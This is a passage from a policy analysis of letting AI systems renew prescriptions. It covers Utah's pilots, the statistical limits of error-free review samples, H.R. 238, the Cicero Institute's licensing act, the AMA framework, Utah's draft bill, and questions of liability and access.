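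The acne pilot has the best design of the three. Comparing its two independent reviewers' decisions can show how often physicians disagree with each other, which Doctronic's figures do not. After a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review. The possible harm is also smaller, since most mistakes with these creams cause irritation or leave the acne untreated.

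Checking afterwards is in some ways easier to defend for renewals than for first prescriptions. One more day of a drug will usually not harm a patient who has taken it for years without trouble, whereas a new drug may cause an allergic reaction with the first dose. This reasoning does not apply to a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail since the last prescription.

### What 250 cases without a serious error can show

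If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero, because a rare error may not have come up.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no errors is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* very close to 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, not an estimate of the true rate.

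| Cases reviewed with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors this would allow in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A clean first phase would therefore rule out a disastrous system but not a fairly dangerous one. If one renewal in 10,000 caused a serious injury, the first two phases together (1,250 cases) would have an 88% chance of including none, and the next 100,000 renewals would cause about ten.

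Even these limits are optimistic, because they hold only if reviewers recognize every serious error. If reviewers notice only half, the limit doubles, and the true rate could be as high as 2.4% after 250 cases with no serious errors found. The cases must also be independent, but Doctronic says that many patients come back for second and third prescriptions, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people. Any change to the AI or its list of drugs also makes the earlier cases less informative.

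Requiring 250 prescriptions in each drug group helps, but a group can include a rarely used drug. If only 10 of the 250 prescriptions were for that drug, finding no errors among those 10 would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 26% for the drug.

The monthly samples in the third phase would eventually include many cases. In 100,000 renewals, a 5% sample is 5,000 cases and a 10% sample is 10,000. But if those 100,000 included ten serious errors, the 5% sample would have only a 40% chance of containing any of them, and the 10% sample a 65% chance. Sampling can measure how safe the system is, but it protects very few of the patients whose renewals are wrong, because no physician would have looked at the other 90% or more of the renewals.

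Nobody has asked busy clinics to prove an error rate near zero, so it would be unfair to demand that of AI. A patient who runs out of lisinopril because she cannot get an appointment may have a stroke. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their drugs as prescribed, though many of them stop for reasons that easier renewals would not change. An AI that makes a few serious errors per 100,000 renewals could easily do more good than harm. To find out, the state would need to compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed in the usual way, but the agreement does not provide for a comparison group.

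Reviewers could also use their time better by checking every blood thinner renewal and very few allergy tablet renewals, rather than a flat percentage of all cases. They could include some cases with known mistakes to see whether physicians catch them. To find the rarest harms, following patients through pharmacy and hospital records would probably work better than rereading the AI's notes, because a patient who goes to hospital with dangerously high potassium will appear in those records even if the AI never asked about her last blood test.

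## 2025 and 2026: proposals to license AI

Utah's agreements suspend licensing rules for one product at a time, for three years at most. Several proposals would give AI more lasting authority over clinical decisions. A bill in Congress would let software count as a prescriber, and the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, wants states to license companies that treat patients through AI. The AMA would authorize AI only for defined functions. Some academics want AI to earn a licence roughly as a physician does, by passing tests and then practising under supervision.

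### H.R. 238: software as a prescriber

Representative David Schweikert's bill, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238, 2025), would add AI to the practitioners "licensed by law" whom federal drug law allows to prescribe. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, the AI would need a state statute authorizing it "to prescribe the drug involved" and approval, clearance or authorization from the FDA. Emergency use authorization, which requires less evidence than full approval, would meet the FDA requirement.

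A state could therefore let AI renew lisinopril but not a blood thinner. The FDA condition does not require that the AI be authorized specifically for prescribing, so under a literal reading, a program cleared to examine retinas would meet it. Legislatures are unlikely to let such a program prescribe, but the state statute would be the main safeguard. The bill has no rules on supervision, insurance or liability, so those would also depend on the state.

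Stewart (2025) reported in *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine* that physicians who study AI wanted more research before AI writes prescriptions, if it ever does.

Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and by June 2026 it had no cosponsors and had not moved beyond referral to a House committee, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. A 2023 bill with similar wording failed.

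### The Cicero Institute: a licence for the company

Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. It would create a new kind of health care provider, a company with a state licence to treat patients through AI. This report describes version 2.0, from August 2026. The institute posted version 2.1 in September. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, describes the same main provisions in version 2.1.

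The Act sorts AI into four roles:

- **Informational** AI provides data but suggests no clinical action.
- **Advisory** AI suggests diagnoses or treatments to a clinician or directly to a patient, who decides what to do.
- **Supervised autonomous** AI carries out a decision while a licensed clinician is able to intervene.
- **Fully autonomous** AI diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a person supervising each case.

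Whether the company needs a licence, and at which level, also depends on the patient's condition:

| Condition | Informational | Advisory | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | None | None | None, or L2 if the AI orders drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | None | None | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | None | L1, if people rely on it in place of a clinician's own judgement | L2 | L3 |

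A company whose AI is exempt may still take a voluntary licence, called L0, to bill for the service separately. At L2 and L3, the AI may prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances.

Lisinopril treats high blood pressure, a chronic condition, so a company whose AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy would need an L2 licence if a clinician supervised the AI and an L3 licence if not. If a physician must approve each renewal first, as in the opening phase of Utah's pilot, the AI is arguably only advisory and needs no licence. Under the Act, advisory output must not substitute for the clinician's judgement, but the Act has no test for whether a physician who approves renewals is exercising that judgement.

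The advisory exemption also weakens one of the Cicero Institute's main arguments. In a summary of the same title for legislators, the institute objects that consumer health apps have "zero oversight" and promises to bring AI "inside the regulatory tent". But a chatbot that advised a woman to halve her lisinopril dose would apparently still need no licence, as long as it left the choice to her.

### From application to full licence

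The state would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and another 90 to decide on it, or 120 if the company's plans needed a full research ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days once it swore that it met the insurance, safety and reporting requirements. This would protect companies from officials who stall, but it could also allow AI to start treating patients because a licensing office was short of staff.

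First licences are normally provisional for two years, though the state may shorten this for a company that clearly meets its benchmarks. During the provisional period, the state may restrict where the AI is used, how many patients it treats and for which conditions, and may require physicians to confirm a set number of its decisions.

The limits on location and patient numbers have a wide exception. With a physician's referral or attestation, the AI may treat a consenting patient who lives in an area short of clinicians, has several chronic illnesses or cannot get a timely appointment. These patients may have the most to gain, but some are also the hardest to treat safely, and the AI could treat them before it was fully licensed.

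To earn a license, the AI must do at least as well as a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in a similar specialty. The state would publish benchmarks based on this standard, but setting them will be difficult. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI asked whether a sepsis algorithm should be 95%, 80% or 70% accurate, and told Tanner that "we don't know".

### Limits on regulators and on damages

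The governor would appoint a nine-member advisory board and could dismiss its members at any time. Four would be licensed clinicians, four would be experts in fields such as technology, ethics or health administration, and one would represent the public. A new general rule that materially restricted licensed AI would need six votes. The state would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

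Four members could therefore block a restriction, while relaxing a rule would need no special majority. A new safety benchmark would also need the two-thirds vote if it made entering the market materially harder. The state could still suspend one company's licence without that vote. The medical board could not discipline physicians merely for relying on licensed AI.

An injured patient could sue the company, because the Act recognizes a provider–patient relationship between them. During the provisional period, if the company was in substantial compliance, a cap set by each state would limit non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain. The cap would not limit compensation for medical costs or lost earnings, and it would not apply to gross negligence. Many states already cap such damages for physicians, but this cap would apply when regulators knew least about the AI. Retired patients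 would lose the most because they have few earnings to claim for.

Every company at L2 or L3 would have to name a physician as medical director to oversee the AI's clinical scope, safety rules and handling of difficult cases. Holding that title would not by itself make the physician liable for the AI's errors or count as practising medicine on the AI's patients. This is fair to someone who never sees those patients, but it means no individual clinician would have to answer for a fully autonomous decision.

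The patient's right to human review also weakens as the AI's autonomy increases. At L2, the company must tell patients that they can ask for a person to review the decision, possibly at extra cost. At L3, patients must acknowledge that the AI has no routine human oversight. They must also be told that they may seek care from a human clinician instead, but this option is of little use to someone who came to the AI because no clinician was available.

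### Iowa, Idaho and the next states

Legislators introduced earlier versions of the Cicero act in Iowa and Idaho in 2026, and neither passed. Iowa's *House Study Bill 766* had the same autonomy levels, prescribing powers and two-thirds rule as version 2.0, but an 11-member board would have granted licences. Version 2.0 gives that power to a state official whom the board advises.

The act may soon reach other states. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among mostly conservative state legislators, has posted it as a draft that its members have not yet approved (ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*). Montana could be next, according to *Healthcare workers warn*, an article by AFT, a union that represents nurses and resident physicians as well as teachers.

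### The AMA: authority for a function

The AMA has tried to accommodate more capable AI without treating it as a physician. In June 2026 it adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker" (AMA). AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted in March 2026, proposed that the AMA write model laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing and against independent licences for AI "providers".

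The AMA's October framework instead concerns AI agents that take over clinical functions. Bihorac quotes its principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". A footnote defines licensure as permission to work "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". The framework poses four questions about what the AI may do, in which situations, and who is accountable (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*).

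Under this approach, AI might gain authority to renew prescriptions for a short list of blood pressure drugs for adults with normal recent blood tests. If a patient mentioned chest pain, the AI would have to refer her to a clinician, whose licence covers whatever is wrong. The AMA cannot grant this authority itself, so a hospital or government would have to put the framework into practice.

The June and October positions are hard to reconcile if "clinical authority" includes renewing a prescription without a physician's review, but easier to reconcile if a physician still directs the AI. In November the AMA again distinguished supporting health care from practising medicine, under a headline saying that AI can help physicians "but don't call it doctor". It was less clear about which decisions AI may make alone than about what to call it.

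The AMA's liability brief, also from October, is more definite and assigns responsibility by each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for what they build, health systems for where and how they use the AI, and physicians for the judgement they can "meaningfully exercise". A physician who cannot realistically check the AI would therefore not be held responsible for its mistake.

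### Licensing AI the way clinicians are licensed

Some academics think the comparison with physicians is a useful way to test AI. In 2024 David Blumenthal, a former federal health technology official, and Bakul Patel, who had moved from the FDA to Google, suggested regulating generative AI more like clinicians than like devices. The FDA normally reviews a device for a stated use, but people can ask a language model about almost anything in medicine. In 2025 Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues made a similar case for a clinical licence.

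For prescription renewals, such a licence could work in three stages. The AI would first take an examination on simulated patients, some with hidden dangers such as a failing kidney or an undisclosed pregnancy. It would then work in selected clinics, where physicians would approve each renewal and record its errors, much as senior doctors supervise a resident. A full licence would then cover only the drugs and patients it had handled well. The licence would expire after a fixed time, and to renew it the AI would have to pass an examination on new cases and show good results from practice.

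Another idea is to have one federal office certify AI for the whole country. It could afford tests that a small state's medical board could not, and companies could apply once instead of in each state. But states decide who may practise medicine, so Congress would have to override them or persuade them to accept the certificate.

### Utah's draft bill

Utah is now considering permanent rules. On 24 November 2026, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session and asked for comments. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of AI system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision". A directive system acts under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous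 system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review.

The draft defines meaningful review, which few existing laws do. A licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and the draft lists five things that do not count as meaningful review. If the final law keeps this definition, a company could not call its system assistive because a physician approves its renewals without evaluating each one. The company would also be liable as a provider, with no protection from malpractice claims.

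### One renewal under each proposal

The table applies each proposal to AI that renews lisinopril.

| Proposal | Who may decide | Who is answerable | What earns permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 238 | The AI, if a state statute lets it prescribe lisinopril | Left to state law | FDA authorization, plus whatever the state requires |
| Cicero act | The AI, with a supervising clinician at L2 or alone at L3 | The company | A provisional licence, then results at least as good as a prudent clinician's |
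| AMA framework and brief | The AI, within a defined function | Developer, health system and physician, according to what each controlled | Evidence before use and good performance afterwards |
| Academic clinical licence | The AI, within the scope of its licence | Left to the law that creates the licence | Tests, then supervised practice, then periodic renewal |
| Utah draft | A provider if the system is assistive, otherwise the AI | The company, as a provider | For a directive system, an approved protocol |

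Suppose the AI renews lisinopril for the 58-year-old woman although a test last month showed dangerously high potassium, and she collapses. Under the Cicero act, she would sue the company. Its insurer would pay if she won, though the cap might reduce the award.

Under the AMA's brief, responsibility would depend on why the AI missed the result. The developer would be responsible if it had built AI that never looks for blood tests, and the clinic would be responsible if it had failed to connect the AI to its laboratory records. A physician who approved the renewal with the result on the screen would probably share the blame. This is fairer to the defendants, because each pays for what it could have prevented, but worse for the patient, who may face three parties that each blame the other two. A law could combine the approaches by requiring the company to pay the patient first and then letting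 it recover money from whoever else was at fault.

### How far the comparison with clinicians holds

An examination for physicians tests a small sample of what they will need to know. It works reasonably well because someone who can explain kidney failure on paper has usually also learned to notice when a patient looks ill. AI's abilities may not be linked in this way. But AI can take a far longer examination than any board could ask of a physician. It could judge 10,000 simulated renewals in a day, including rare cases that a physician might never see in practice.

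Discipline transfers less well. The threat of losing a licence cannot deter software, so it has to deter the company's managers and investors. Bihorac objects that the Cicero licence binds a company although software makes the decisions, and that the act shields the company's one physician. Suspending the licence would at least stop all the software's unsafe decisions at once, which a medical board cannot do when many physicians make the same mistake. It would also leave all the company's patients without a prescriber on the same day. The act requires a plan for transferring their data within 72 hours if a company closes or loses its licence, but patients who are running out of medication would also need a new prescriber.

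An AI's decisions should be easier to investigate than a physician's, because inspectors can replay a decision made by software but not one made by a person. To make this possible, the Cicero act requires companies to store each version of their AI for two years. However, the rule exempts parts that the company cannot access, including other firms' general-purpose language models, which in many products would be the part that made the decision.

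Retesting could subject AI to stricter requirements for continuing competence than physicians face. Physicians usually keep their licences by paying a fee and completing continuing education, which do not directly measure how well they treat patients. The Cicero act requires annual performance reports and lets the state suspend an AI's licence if its results get worse.

Updates are a harder problem because a company can replace its licensed AI overnight, while a physician changes little in the months after passing an examination. The maker of Germany's mammography software replaced its models three times in 20 months. At that pace, a company could finish its two-year provisional period with AI that had done little of the supervised work. The Cicero act keeps AI within the specifications the company submitted but has no clear rule on which updates need a new review. A licence should probably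 apply to a particular version, with a retest before any change that could affect decisions.

An AI's error can also harm more patients than the same error by one physician. Suppose 200 physicians each handle 5,000 renewals a year, and one of them overlooks a drug interaction that harms one patient in 1,000. That physician's error harms five patients. If one AI handles all million renewals and overlooks the same interaction, its error harms 1,000.

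The total harm would be no greater if each of the 200 physicians had a different but equally harmful blind spot. The AI's errors might be easier to find because they share a pattern, and one correction would fix them all. But the harm keeps growing until someone notices, and insurance designed for one physician will not cover it. The Cicero act's example policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, so it would run out after three $1 million claims. Under the act, the state must consider how many patients the AI treats, so it could and should require much more coverage.

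### Access, nurse practitioners and the objections

Supporters mainly argue that people are already going without care. The Cicero Institute points to struggling rural hospitals and months-long waits for specialists, and expects AI to handle routine work so physicians can focus on complex cases. It compares AI with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and telemedicine, which all gained acceptance through supervised use.

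The nurse practitioner precedent is somewhat persuasive. Physicians' groups have long opposed independent practice by nurse practitioners on safety grounds, but the evidence from primary care has mostly been reassuring. In 2000 Mary Mundinger and colleagues reported a trial that randomly assigned 1,316 patients to nurse practitioners or physicians with comparable authority. After six months, the two groups' health was similar. Among patients with high blood pressure, those assigned to nurse practitioners did slightly better on one of the two blood pressure readings.

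No comparable trial has tested autonomous renewals by AI. Nurse practitioners also had nursing experience and graduate training, and each treated a limited number of patients, whom they could examine.

Nurses and physicians quoted by the AFT reject the idea that AI should fill the gap. Vicky Byrd, who heads the Montana Nurses Association, said the act would give hospitals "one more reason not to invest in safe staffing". Michael Massey, a resident physician in Maryland, predicted that fewer doctors would choose primary care if AI took over routine visits. Both effects are plausible, but avoiding them would not help patients who cannot get an appointment now.

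The company would need insurance and could lose its licence, so Massey also overstates the problem when he says that there did not seem to be "any accountability". The act partly addresses his concern that AI will bill for as much as possible, because state health programmes would normally pay for results or a fixed amount per patient instead of per service. However, a fixed payment creates an incentive to do too little, such as skipping a blood test before a prescription renewal.

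Each side accuses the other of protecting its own income. The act includes a finding that oversight should not serve the economic interests of traditional health professions, and the unions fear that hospitals could use such language to attack minimum staffing rules. Bihorac replies that the damages cap, the two-thirds rule and the insurance provisions serve the interests of AI companies. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI*, an earlier pitch for the act, supports Bihorac's point because it promises investors legal certainty and a way to avoid the years-long wait for federal device clearance.

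The access argument would be stronger if the act required companies to serve people who lack care. The state may confine AI to underserved areas during the provisional period, but a full licence allows a company to work anywhere in the state, with no duty to accept patients in those areas.
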